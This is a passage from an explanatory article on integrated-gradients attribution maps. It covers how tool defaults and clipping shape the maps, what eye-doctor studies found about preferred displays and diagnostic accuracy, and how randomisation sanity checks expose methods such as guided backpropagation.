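A classifier gives each class a score, and a map usually explains only one of those scores. A doctor who looks at an unlabelled map can't tell whether it explains the score for "severe" or for "moderate" disease. Labelling the map with the class and its score prevents this confusion. Sundararajan and colleagues also list the display settings in one example, a photograph of an indigo bunting.

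The settings deserve a place because they can change a map as much as a change in the model could. Without them, a developer who compares maps from two versions of a network can't tell whether the network changed or someone switched on the tidying. A useful label for a retinal map might read:

> The score for severe diabetic retinopathy is 0.90 for this image and 0.02 for the black baseline. The map shows only positive attributions, tidied with a 3 × 3 window. Outlines mark 3 of the 14 regions, and these 3 hold 55% of the positive attribution.

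The doctor can see from the last item that the picture leaves out 11 regions and nearly half of the evidence for the diagnosis. The software has to add up the attributions before it clips or tidies them to get that percentage.

### What the default settings hide

Many developers draw maps with existing tools, so the tools' default settings determine what viewers see. Google Cloud's Vertex AI service returns a predicted class with a picture of the attributions. *Configure feature-based visualization settings*, from the service's documentation, lists options for drawing outlines or pixels, which attribution signs to show, the upper and lower clipping limits, and how the photograph appears. The table compares the service's defaults for integrated gradients with those of two other tools.

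| Setting | Google Cloud | Captum | Nain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Outlines | Heatmap | Coloured pixels |
| Signs | Positive only | Both, without distinction | Positive only |
| Upper limit | 99.9th percentile | Caps the scores that hold the top 2% of the total | Caps the scores that hold the top 0.1% of the total |
| Lower limit | 62nd percentile | None | None |
| Photograph | None | None | Original colours, under the map and beside it |

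Seldon's Alibi library has the same defaults as Captum for the form, the signs and the upper limit, so a developer who switches between them will face the same drawbacks.

#### Google Cloud

The default overlay is "none", so the outlines appear without the photograph, which defeats their main purpose. The sample configuration in the documentation adds the photograph in grey, but it also raises the lower limit from 62 to 70, which hides more of the weak attributions. Showing only positive attributions hides evidence against the label. Google Cloud suggests switching to negative attributions when debugging a model.

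A developer who shows both positive and negative attributions needs to choose a colour scheme that distinguishes them. Google Cloud's default scheme uses green for positive and pink for negative, but its all-red and all-green schemes give both the same colour.

The effect of the upper limit is less clear. Google Cloud describes it as excluding attributions above the chosen percentile from the highlighted areas. Taken literally, this would remove the strongest pixels from the map, whereas clipping in the 2019 paper keeps them at maximum brightness.

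The service probably caps the high scores rather than excluding them. Nain's code and *visualization.py* have options with similar names and the same upper limit of 99.9, and both cap the high scores and set only the low ones to zero. Google Cloud also presents the two limits as a way to see areas of strong attribution more easily, and removing the strongest pixels would make those areas harder to see. But neither program is Google's own, and the documentation doesn't give a formula. A user can find out by drawing the same map twice in pixel mode, with the lower limit at 0 and the upper limit first at 100 and then at 50. If the strongest areas go blank in the second map, the service excludes them.

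The word "percentile" is ambiguous too. It normally refers to a share of the pixels, as in the 2019 paper's description of clipping the top 1% of pixels. In Nain's code and *visualization.py*, it refers to a share of the total attribution, so a lower limit of 62 would keep only the strongest pixels that together hold 38% of the total.

The difference is large because the attribution has a long tail. Across the 63 images in the 2019 paper, about 15% of the pixels held 80% of the attribution magnitude. If Google's limit counts pixels, the default keeps the top 38% of them, which on such images probably hold well over 80% of the attribution. If it counts attribution, the default discards 62% of the attribution before drawing outlines. Labelling the picture with the share of attribution it shows would remove this uncertainty.

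#### Captum

By default, Captum draws a blue heatmap of absolute values, so evidence for the label looks the same as evidence against it. It leaves out the photograph, the title and the colour bar. However, it adds up a pixel's three colour channels before discarding the sign, so opposite contributions within a pixel offset each other.

Nain's code chooses the sign before it combines the channels. For a pixel with attributions of −4, +3 and 0 in its three channels, Captum adds these to get −1 and leaves the pixel blank on a map of positive attributions. Nain's code keeps the +3 and colours the pixel green. On a negative map, it keeps the −4 and colours the same pixel red.

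By default, Captum caps the largest scores that together make up 2% of the total. In the fireboat map, the top 500 pixels held 7.7% of the attribution magnitude, so this cap would affect at most about 130 pixels. The 2019 paper clipped the top 1% of pixels, which is about 500 even in a small image of 224 by 224. Captum's default therefore brightens the long tail less.

The rule can also have no effect when one pixel dominates. In the earlier example of ten pixels with attributions from 3 to 50, the largest pixel holds half of the total. The threshold equals the largest attribution, so the rule caps nothing and the map is the same as on a linear scale. Nain's limit of 0.1% is even weaker, so the default map is nearly linear and leaves most of the tail too faint to see.

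Captum's optional colour bar shows only relative values, because the library divides all the attributions by the threshold before drawing them. The scale runs from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 1 if the map distinguishes signs. Two scans whose attributions differ by a factor of ten can therefore have identical maps and colour bars. A developer who wants viewers to notice the difference has to print the score and the threshold in the title.

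A few settings fix most of these problems. In Captum, setting the sign to "all" and the method to the blended heatmap shows positive and negative attributions in different colours over a grey copy of the photograph. The default colours are red and green, which many colour-blind people confuse, but the user can change them. The masked displays can't use the "all" setting, because a mask can only vary how much of the photograph it reveals. With Captum's default setting, absolute values, they reveal the parts of the photograph that counted against the label as well as those that counted for it.

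## Which maps did eye doctors prefer, and did the maps help them?

In the 2019 experiments by Sundararajan and colleagues, eye doctors mostly preferred outlines and unclipped maps to clipped maps. The experiments did not measure whether any of these improved diagnosis. In a related study that did measure diagnosis, maps from integrated gradients were associated with better grading of diseased eyes and worse grading of healthy ones. In most cases, the maps gave doctors no benefit beyond that of seeing the model's grades.

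### How the doctors chose

Five board-certified ophthalmologists took part in the 2019 experiments, and two of them independently judged each retinal photograph. Each doctor first graded the photograph for diabetic retinopathy on a five-level international scale, or marked it ungradable. The doctor then saw two pictures of the same attributions side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported that evaluation. Doctors could also tick reasons for their choice, such as one picture missing important features or highlighting irrelevant ones.

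For 87 photographs, the eye doctors chose between an unclipped map on a linear scale and a clipped version, which capped attributions at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th percentile to zero. For 51 photographs, they chose between the clipped version and outlines.

| Comparison | Photographs | Preferred picture | Its main weakness | Main weakness of the other picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
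| Unclipped or clipped | 87 | Unclipped, by about 2 to 1 | Missed important features | Highlighted irrelevant features |
| Outlines or clipped | 51 | Outlines, by about 2 to 1 | Missed important features | Less clear |

Doctors chose the clipped map over the unclipped one mostly because the unclipped map had missed something. If it already covered the essential features, they saw no benefit in showing more, because the extra features seemed less relevant.

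The doctors also cited missed features in 31 of the 36 judgements against outlines. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the tidying operations remove small features before the software draws the outlines. When the outlines missed nothing, the doctors strongly preferred them.

In both comparisons, doctors preferred the map that they more often criticised for missing important features. One possible reason is that they had already graded the photograph. If a doctor has already seen a lesion, it matters little that the map leaves it out, but every stray highlight takes effort to dismiss. A doctor who wants the map to catch what she overlooked would mind missing features more than stray highlights.

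### Was the clipping too strong?

The paper's main medical example, the photograph of severe retinopathy whose linear map left many haemorrhages dark, went against the overall trend. Both doctors who judged it preferred the clipped map, saying that the unclipped one missed the most important features or did not highlight them enough. Severity may explain this preference, because clipping can reveal much more in an eye full of lesions than in a healthy one, but the paper does not break the preferences down by severity.

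Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that their clipping was probably too aggressive. They set the limit at the 95th percentile, which in an image of a million pixels gives about 50,000 pixels the maximum brightness, five times as many as the 99th-percentile limit they used for the fireboat. The doctors' complaints about irrelevant features also fit this explanation. However, the experiment tested only one clipping setting, so we don't know whether a milder one would have beaten the unclipped map.

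Another possible explanation for the complaints is that the model did use the features that doctors called irrelevant. A doctor can tell whether a highlighted feature matters for diagnosing retinopathy, but not whether it affected the model's grade. If these features did affect the grade, the clipped map correctly showed them, and weaker clipping would please the doctors by hiding part of how the model reached its grade.

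### The notch

The clipped map of the severe case also highlights the notch, which Sundararajan and colleagues guessed was a trace of the camera. They present this as a success for the map because it may have exposed a fault in the model or its training data. A model that relied on the notch might grade a healthy patient too severely if the photograph came from the same make of camera.

They did not test their guess about the camera. A developer could check whether photographs with a notch have a different mix of grades in the training data, then paint over the notch and see whether the model's score changes. The second check matters because the notch could look bright on the map and still have little effect on the score if the positive and negative attributions around it cancel out.

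A doctor in the preference experiments could only have ticked "irrelevant" for the notch, which counts against the map. The doctor would tick the same box for a patch of retina that does predict the disease but that doctors have never learned to use. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that an "irrelevant" highlight could be a fault in the model or a useful sign that the model has learned to detect. Doctors' preferences can't distinguish between the two, and a designer who adjusts the display to reduce such complaints may hide both.

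### What the preferences leave out

Sundararajan and colleagues had no independent way to tell which picture was better, so they treated the doctors' preference as the correct answer. To reduce the risk of confirmation bias, they chose a task in which they expected doctors to find all the relevant signs of disease easily. That expectation looks optimistic, because in the related study of diagnosis, doctors working without help missed about a fifth of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy. A doctor who overlooks a haemorrhage and then has to choose the picture that better supports her grade may prefer the one that leaves it out.

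The doctors could report that they had changed their diagnosis after seeing the maps, but the paper does not say how many did. It also does not mention showing them the model's grade. A doctor who had graded an eye as mild might unknowingly have been looking at a map that explained a grade of "severe", and much of that map would seem irrelevant.

Five doctors are also a small sample. The paper's confidence intervals treat every judgement as independent, although each doctor made many of them. With two doctors per photograph, the clipping comparison produced about 174 judgements, or about 35 per doctor if they shared the work equally. The overall result would still be 2 to 1 if three doctors always chose the unclipped map and the other two chose the clipped map five times out of six. In that case, a different five doctors might have reversed the result.

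The outline comparison changed both morphological clarity and layer separation, because outlines also leave more of the photograph visible. The paper attributes the doctors' preference to clarity, but they may instead have liked being able to see the retina.

The doctors also didn't have time to compare unclipped maps directly with outlines. They preferred both to the clipped map by a similar margin, unclipped maps because they had fewer irrelevant highlights and outlines because they were clearer. We therefore can't predict which of the two they would prefer, if either.

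### Did the maps improve diagnosis?

Sundararajan and colleagues write that they should ideally have measured the accuracy of doctors who used the maps. Three of them had already worked on a study that did so, although it did not compare ways of drawing the maps. In that study, *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one retina fellow grade 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. About 70% of the photographs showed no retinopathy, according to *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019), for which Ophthalmology Times interviewed one of the researchers, a consultant to Google.

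Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy* explains that each doctor read each photograph once, with either no help, the model's grades, or the grades and a map. The grades appeared as a bar chart of the model's scores for the five levels of disease, so a doctor could see how far the top score exceeded the others. The researchers then compared the doctors' answers with reference grades from a panel of specialists.

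The table shows how well the doctors detected moderate or worse retinopathy. *Sensitivity* is the share of these cases that they caught, and *specificity* is the share of the other cases that they correctly ruled out. The last two rows apply the percentages to an imaginary group of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have moderate or worse disease.

| | No help | Grades | Grades and map |
|---|---|---|---|
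| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |
| Cases caught, out of 200 | 159 | 175 | 177 |
| False alarms, out of 800 | 27 | 31 | 36 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the grades. In the imaginary group, the grades help doctors catch 16 more cases and cause 4 more false alarms. Adding the map helps them catch 2 more cases and causes 5 more false alarms. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the differences from adding the map may be due to chance.

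### Diseased eyes and healthy eyes

The maps had a clearer effect on whether doctors chose the exact grade out of five. With grades and a map, accuracy rose for patients with retinopathy (P < 0.001) and fell for patients without it (P = 0.006). The fall is compatible with the nearly unchanged specificity in the table, because a doctor who grades a healthy retina as "mild" gets the exact grade wrong but doesn't raise a false alarm for moderate or worse disease.

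*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier abstract of the same study, covers nine doctors and 1,804 photographs, so its sample doesn't exactly match the final one. Doctors chose the right grade for 47.5% of diseased eyes without help, 56.9% with the model's grades, and 61.5% with the grades and a map. The model alone got 57.5% right. Doctors' accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher with the map than with grades alone, which is less than the 5.5-point margin the abstract gives for each of those two figures.

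The abstract also reports that maps helped more than grades alone when an eye had some disease but the model was uncertain, when the photograph was poor, and when the most advanced form of the disease came with features that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. In these cases, the doctor has a reason to search the photograph again and can use the map to decide where to look. But a study that examines many subgroups will find some differences by chance, so these results need confirmation.

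A healthy eye has no lesions for a map to highlight. But if the software scales each map to its own maximum, something will still look bright, and a doctor may mistake a harmless spot for early disease. This would fit the complaints about irrelevant features in the preference experiments, but it is only one possible explanation for the fall in accuracy. It seems less likely that the map hid the retina, since the review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* mentions an option to switch the assistance on and off.

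The net effect of the maps therefore depends on who is being examined. Most people in a screening programme have healthy eyes, so even a small loss of accuracy affects many of them. In a clinic for patients who already have retinopathy, the gain would matter more. A missed case is also more serious than a false alarm, because it can lead to loss of sight, while a false alarm usually means another examination.

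### Who benefited, and from what?

The benefit of assistance also depended on the doctor's expertise. Chief Healthcare Executive reports that general ophthalmologists were 46.3% accurate without help, compared with 57.9% for the model and 62.3% for retina specialists. These figures are probably for diseased eyes, because the model's accuracy is almost the same as in the earlier abstract. With assistance, the general ophthalmologists matched the model, while the specialists did better than the model alone, possibly because they were better at recognising when it was wrong.

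Google's announcement of the study, *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), credits the combination of grades and heatmaps with improving accuracy and does not mention that accuracy fell for patients without retinopathy. Both of its examples show the effect of grades without a map. In one example, two of three unaided doctors missed sight-threatening disease, while all three doctors who saw the model's grades caught it.

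The other example shows how grades can help even when the model's top answer is wrong. The panel had graded the eye as moderate, but two of three unaided doctors saw no retinopathy. The model also gave its highest score to "no retinopathy", and a lower score to "moderate". All three doctors who saw these scores answered "moderate". Sayres and Krause suggest that the lower score may have prompted them to look more carefully. If so, the bar chart made the doctors more careful, as people often hope a map will, without showing them where to look.

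According to Ophthalmology Times, grades made doctors more confident, and adding a map increased their confidence further. Since the map did little for accuracy in most cases, this extra confidence is not good evidence that the map was useful. Assistance made the doctors slower. They sped up in all three conditions during the experiment, most sharply with the maps, so learning to read the maps may have caused some of the delay.

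Sayres and colleagues never showed doctors a map without grades, so we can't tell from this study what a map would do alone. We also can't tell whether the preferred displays from the 2019 experiments would have worked better. To find out, researchers would need to give doctors the same cases with unclipped maps, clipped maps or outlines, then compare their diagnoses with reference grades. They should report results for diseased and healthy eyes separately, because a display may improve diagnosis in one group and worsen it in the other.

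One practical response is to show highlights only when the model finds disease. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán et al., 2025) describes a tool that does this at a Spanish hospital, where general practitioners have used it for screening since 2020. It highlights lesions only when it recommends referring the patient for retinopathy. This avoids misleading highlights on eyes the model correctly judges healthy, but it gives the doctor no hint of where to look when the model misses a lesion. Sensitivity rose for three of the four practitioners after the hospital introduced the tool, but the comparison covers the whole tool, so the highlights may have contributed little.

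## Can you tell by looking whether a map reflects the model?

No, an attribution map can look convincing even when the network behind it has learned nothing. With some methods, a photograph of a bird produces a bird-shaped map whether the network's weights are trained or random. The eye doctors in the 2019 experiments could not have noticed this, because every map they saw came from a trained network. Finding out whether a map depends on the model requires changing the model and checking whether the map changes.

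### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, replaced trained weights with random numbers in Inception-v3 and in two small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They started with the last layer and worked down, randomising one more layer at a time until no trained weights remained. After each step they drew a new map for the same image and label. The last layers turn features such as edges and textures into a score for each label. Once those layers are random, the score for "junco", a small bird, has nothing to do with juncos, so a map that explained the original score should change.

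They compared the maps by *rank correlation*, which ranks the pixels of each map by attribution and measures how well the rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to 0 for unrelated ones. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, no matter how many layers they randomised. Neither did guided Grad-CAM maps, which are guided backpropagation maps multiplied by Grad-CAM maps. For integrated gradients and the plain gradient, the correlation fell at first, then held steady while they randomised the middle of the network. They concluded that random and trained networks produce similar explanations.

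They suspected that the maps mostly reflected the network's design. Even with random weights, the early layers of an image network preserve much of the image. In an earlier experiment, a linear classifier given the output of such layers misclassified only 2% of MNIST digits.

### What the absolute values hid

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to this paper in *A Note About*, tracing the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the comparison. Adebayo and colleagues discarded the signs of the attributions before ranking them. They also included black pixels, which score zero in every network when the baseline is black and make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image.

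Suppose an image of a digit has 20 pixels, 16 of them black. The four bright pixels get attributions of +1, +2, −3 and −4 for a trained network, and +2, −4, +1 and −3 for a random network.

| What we compare | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all 20 pixels | 0.98 |
| Absolute values, four bright pixels | 0 |
| Signed values, all 20 pixels | About 0 |

The two sets of attributions have nothing in common, but the 16 zeros at the bottom of both rankings make them look almost identical. If we keep the signs, the zeros move to the middle of the rankings and no longer create agreement. In a simulation with random numbers, Sundararajan and Taly found that the correlation exceeded 0.8 when only half the pixels were zero in both maps.

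They then repeated the experiment on 50 digits. Without the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer, and stayed there. It stayed above zero because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the change from the baseline, which here is the pixel's brightness. Bright pixels therefore tend to get larger attributions than dim ones even if the gradients are random. To measure this effect alone, they multiplied each image by two different sets of random numbers and compared the results. The average correlation was 0.424, so the maps from trained and random networks were no more alike than two random maps of the same digit. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps fell to 0 even with the black pixels included.

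Like the numbers, the pictures did not distinguish positive from negative attributions. When Sundararajan and Taly drew the two separately, parts of a figure 8 switched from positive to negative as they randomised the layers. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed.

The sum of the attributions, which completeness ties to the network's score, approached zero as the weights became random. The maps still looked equally bright because each had its own brightness scale. Printing the sum beside each map, as Sundararajan and Taly did, makes the change visible.

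Their reply covered only integrated gradients and MNIST. They argued that the experiment had failed to show that the method was untrustworthy, but they did not claim that it was trustworthy. They also conceded that people use the picture and not the scores, so a careless picture can lose information that the scores contain. In this case, the scores depended on the model, but the picture hid that dependence.

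### The results by method

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues expanded their experiments and addressed the reply. They reported rank correlations with and without signs, and added two measures suited to photographs. One compares the edges in the two maps, and the other, the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network could only memorise the shuffled labels. It reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map stays the same when the network is trained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

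| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Highlighted areas become more disconnected | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Most of the digit still counts as positive evidence | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × image | Signs change almost at once, but the bird stays visible | Signs change, but the digit stays visible | Mixed |

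Guided Grad-CAM failed as well. The results for integrated gradients were mixed. They confirm part of the reply, since the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the bird remained recognisable after several more blocks of layers were randomised, and SSIM and the edge measure showed a strong resemblance. The maps explained ordinary photographs, and both measures used signed attributions, so neither black pixels nor missing signs can fully account for the resemblance.

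The most likely cause is the multiplication by the image, which leaves a trace of the image in every map. Whether this is a fault is debatable. For a linear model with random weights and a black baseline, integrated gradients returns a noisy copy of the image. That map is correct for such a model, because the image's bright pixels do tend to contribute more than its dim ones. But a person who sees a digit in the map may well conclude that the network has learned to recognise digits. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

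In their most alarming example, they trained a network to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, then drew guided backpropagation maps from it and from a copy with entirely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. Guided backpropagation maps also closely resembled the output of an *edge detector*, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

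A bug exaggerated some of these results. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that it had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers. It may have affected the X-ray comparison too. Guided backpropagation is still flawed, though, because the maps they made with it also stayed the same when they randomised only the last layer. That layer determines the label, so a method that doesn't depend on it cannot explain why the network chose one label over another.

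### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in that it discards negative signals at each ReLU. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that this step can make the method reproduce the input image.

In a small example, a patch has two pixels, one bright (1) and one black (0), and the network has eight filters. The filters have four patterns: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each pattern appears twice, once with an output weight of +1 and once with −1. The four patterns respond to the patch with 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the ReLU sets the last two to zero.

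- The plain gradient adds up the active filters times their output weights. Each filter with a weight of +1 cancels its twin with −1, which leaves (0, 0). In a real random network the cancellation is imperfect, and the result is noise.
- Guided backpropagation discards the filters with negative output weights. The remaining two add up to (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which has the same pattern as the patch.

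If we reverse all the output weights, as though asking about a different label, guided backpropagation keeps the other twin of each filter and gives (2, 0) again, so the picture depends on the patch but not on the label.

More generally, the filters that respond to a patch tend to resemble it, so their average looks like the patch as long as none is subtracted. Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the whole image if there are enough random filters.

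The number of filters needed is realistic because each filter covers only a small patch. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and about a thousand such filters are enough to recover an image closely. A network that connects every hidden unit to every pixel has to recover the whole image at once, and even with 70,000 units it gave a worse picture than a network with 64 small filters.

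In a trained network, the early filters respond mainly to edges, so smooth areas such as sky drop out and outlines remain. The resulting map seems to highlight the important object. To test whether it does, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, labelled it "busby", a kind of tall fur hat. The gradient map changed drastically, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, switching labels also changed the gradient maps far more than the guided backpropagation maps.

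Other methods give nearly the same map for every label, but for a different reason. Common versions of LRP pass only positive credit backwards through the layers. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends 60% of its credit to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. Credit that starts on the "cat" unit is split 60–40 after one layer, 52–48 after two and 50.4–49.6 after three. Credit that starts on the "dog" unit is split 49.6–50.4 after three layers, which is almost the same.

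Sixt and colleagues proved that repeated mixing of this kind makes the starting point matter less and less. For one image in VGG-16, one version of LRP gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Among the tested methods that alter the backward signal, only DeepLIFT passed, because it lets positive and negative credit influence each other. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by using the network's true gradients.

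### When two similar maps are both right

Accurate maps of a trained network and a random one can look alike, although the randomisation test assumes that a map should change when the weights do. For example, an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so both networks may respond mainly to the digit. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that many ImageNet photographs cause the same problem because they show one object in the middle of the frame.

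They therefore designed tasks where a trained network should rely on different evidence from a random one. In one task, the network had to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing. In another, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The random network's guided backpropagation map covered both photographs, while the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed.

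The evidence is mainly example maps that the reader has to compare by eye, so it cannot show how reliably guided backpropagation passes the test. It is also consistent with guided backpropagation being insensitive to labels. Nie and colleagues found that the trained filters determine which patches the method draws, and training on the pairs can teach those filters to ignore baboons. The maps would then differ between a trained and a random network, but could still be the same for two labels in one network.

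Randomising from the output down has another problem, because the lower layers keep their trained weights until last. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can make the lake affect the score, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after the randomisation. When they kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest, the LRP maps still showed the outline of a fish and the fingers holding it, and the lake and the grass were still marked as unimportant.

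Strong features also tend to stay important when the weights are randomised. A weak signal can outweigh a strong one if it happens to get a much larger weight, but this is rare when the signals differ greatly in strength. Suppose every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as every signal in another group of the same size. According to a theorem by Binder and colleagues, the chance that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution to a randomised unit is at most about 3%.

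Randomising a layer barely changes the output of some networks. ResNet-34, another image classifier, has *skip connections*, which carry signals past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one of its late layers, the scores for the 1,000 labels remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map hardly changed either, and a larger change would have made it less faithful. So a similar map after randomisation counts against a method only if the network's behaviour has changed.

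### Noise gets the best score

The verdict also depends on how the tester measures similarity. Binder and colleagues proved that random noise gets close to the best possible score when the measure is SSIM. If two patches have the same average value, and we ignore a small constant, SSIM is

SSIM = 2 × covariance / (variance of first patch + variance of second patch).

Suppose a method ignores the weights completely, so its map is the same before and after randomisation. If each patch has a variance of 1, the covariance and SSIM are also 1, and the method clearly fails the test. If the method then adds fresh noise with a variance of 9 each time it draws a map, the covariance stays at 1 but both variances rise to 10. SSIM falls to 2/20 = 0.1, so the method looks sensitive to the weights although it still ignores them.

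Plain gradients in deep networks are naturally noisy, which may be one reason they do so well on these randomisation tests. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient and integrated gradients on tests that blur the highest-scoring parts of an image, but guided backpropagation did worse on the randomisation test. A lower similarity score is therefore poor evidence of a better method, though blurring tests have their own faults and don't settle which method is best. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

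*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising a network's weights makes its output less smooth, which makes the gradients noisier. In its experiments, the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero after only the last layer was randomised. Part of such a fall could come from the added noise rather than from a change in what the map explains.

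Different measures can disagree about the same maps. Grad-CAM passed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, but its maps were among those that changed least by SSIM, close to guided backpropagation. Its broad, smooth regions may keep the SSIM score high even when they move somewhat. In a test of a different model, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found more similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation. Pearson correlation gives more weight to a few very large attributions, while rank correlation treats each step in the ranking equally. This choice can matter a great deal because most attribution maps have a long tail of small scores.

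### Repairing the test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two changes, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) developed. The first reduces the effect of noise by sampling. The second randomises all the weights at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex, instead of comparing the maps from before and after.

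The second change removes two of the faults. No trained lower layers remain to preserve the old pattern, and a method that always returns noise gains nothing, because its map is already as disorderly as it can be. But the test may still be too lenient. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation draws every fine detail of the image when VGG-16 has random weights, and only selected parts when it has trained ones. Randomizing the weights would therefore probably make its maps more complex, so the method might pass even though it is insensitive to labels.

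The order of randomisation also matters. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffled a network's weights in three ways and compared the resulting maps with the original by rank correlation. For the fourth layer, the correlation was 0.02 when shuffling from the top down, −0.18 from the bottom up, and 0.92 when only that layer was shuffled. A tester who shuffled only that layer might think the method ignored the weights. Binder and colleagues expect randomisation from the bottom up to be more informative, because it removes strong features that otherwise survive.

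*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, adds useful controls. It randomises the model five times, with different random numbers each time. It then compares maps from the trained model with maps from the randomised models, the randomised models' maps with one another, and both kinds of map with the input data. For integrated gradients, the pattern of results was stable across predictions. The comparisons with the input can show whether a map mostly copies the data, and the comparison among the randomised models' maps shows how much similarity to expect when the model has learned nothing. Sundararajan and Taly's figure of 0.424 served the same purpose in 2018. Without it, a correlation of 0.4 would have looked like evidence that integrated gradients partly ignores the network.

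### What a pass or a fail shows

A pass shows that the weights affect the map, but not that they affect it in the right way. A method could seed a random number generator with the weights and draw the resulting noise. It would pass because its maps would change completely with every new set of weights, even though they would explain nothing about the model.

Researchers often infer more than this from a pass. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), however, concludes only that its new method, which passes, is sensitive to the model's parameters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* takes low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model really uses. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the test as a measure of fidelity, which could encourage the stronger interpretation. Yona and Greenfeld worry that the test is too weak to distinguish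 between the many methods that pass it.

A method can fail for several reasons. It may ignore part of the network, as guided backpropagation ignores the last layer. The two networks may rely on the same parts of the image, or the randomisation may have left the network's output largely unchanged. The scores may also have changed in a way that the display or the similarity measure doesn't show. A fail is most damaging when the output has clearly changed and there is a mathematical reason for the map to stay the same. Both are true for guided backpropagation.

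A developer running the test can reduce these ambiguities by first confirming that randomising the weights changes the network's scores, then comparing signed attributions and leaving out pixels that match the baseline. For integrated gradients, they should also multiply the image by random numbers to see how much similarity the image alone produces. They should also compare the trained network's maps for two labels, which needs no randomisation and would have exposed the main fault in guided backpropagation.

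## Are newer versions of integrated gradients more accurate or only cleaner?

The newer versions make cleaner maps, but there is little evidence that they describe the model more accurately. They usually beat the original on automatic tests with ordinary photographs, but several of these tests give tidier maps higher scores whether or not they are more accurate. On retinal photographs, some of the newer methods scored much lower than the original.

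Closing, opening and clipping change only the displayed map, so the original scores remain available. Most of the methods below change the attributions themselves. This is better if the specks come from faulty attributions, but worse if the model really does rely on scattered pixels, because no display setting can recover the lost evidence.

Integrated gradients accounts exactly for how the model's output changes along the straight line from baseline to image. A method that follows a different path passes through different images, so its map can differ without either map being wrong. To call the specks an error, researchers need evidence about the model that doesn't depend on how the map looks.

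### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to an image many times, computes the gradient map of each copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the specks come from tiny, meaningless fluctuations in the gradient. For example, take

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

The output never differs from x by more than 0.01, but the gradient, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. The gradient's average over a small neighbourhood is about 1, which summarizes the function much better.

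They looked for such fluctuations in Inception-v3 by following one pixel's gradient between two versions of a photograph that look identical to a person. The gradient changed sharply along the way, which shows that fluctuations exist but not that they cause the specks. The researchers called their explanation a conjecture and conceded that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision.

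The SmoothGrad paper compares maps by eye. In 200 random images, SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient or integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps when it worked, even though its maps barely change when the label does.

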